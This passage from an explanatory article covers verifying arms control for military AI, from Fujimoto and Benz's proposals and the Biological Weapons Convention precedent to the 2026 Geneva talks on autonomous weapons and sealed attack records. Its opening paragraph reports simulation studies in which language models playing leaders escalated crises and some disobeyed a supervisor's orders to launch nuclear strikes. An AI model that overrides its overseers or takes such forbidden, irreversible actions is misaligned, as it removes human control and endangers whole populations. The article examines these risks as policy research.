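Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work on these problems with arms control specialists before governments need the answers. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated verifiable limits on nuclear weapons while each was preparing to destroy the other. Their argument also covers AI that advises commanders. They cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

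These were simulations, so they are weak evidence of how an armed force would use a model. But they point to a problem that nuclear inspectors did not have. A government could sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to guarantee that its own system would comply. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each state may be safer if it insists that its adversaries keep humans in control.

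They also propose research on limiting the computing power used for military AI, because computing power can be measured. They expect computing power to track risk more closely in military systems than in civilian ones, but nobody has tested this. A limit might work for large command models, but it would be of little use against the drone, whose classifier is small enough to train on a few graphics cards.

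Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the obstacles. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They concede it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

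Fujimoto and Benz's most worrying precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They give three reasons: many governments and companies are involved, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

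The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this concern. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme until the early 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose confidential information. Altmann objects to code inspection for very similar reasons.

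A ban without inspections can still work. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect several such bans, including one on lasers designed to blind people. But those lasers were never as useful to armies as autonomous drones may be, so the temptation to cheat is greater with drones.

### Treaty talks in late 2026

The ban on blinding lasers is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. On November 21, 2026, a conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it is binding.

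About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). In October, Peru's ambassador had proposed completing a draft treaty by 2028, and 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

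*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed on the conference's last night. At about 2 a.m., it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's view seems more accurate, since any member can still veto a binding rule in 2028.

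The experts adopted a report on September 4, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the group's progress.

The wording that states choose will affect what anyone can verify. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If states banned such weapons, an inspector would have to show that a drone's software has no option to do this, which Gubrud and Altmann consider virtually impossible. If states instead required a person to control every attack, as Altmann recommends, sealed records could provide evidence of compliance.

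Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997. This route might lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons sooner, but the United States and Russia could stay out of it, and inspectors would then have no right to examine their weapons.

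Altmann thinks states could use sealed records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. If one government accused another of an autonomous attack like the one alleged in Libya, the accused government could release the record of that attack, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had changed it.
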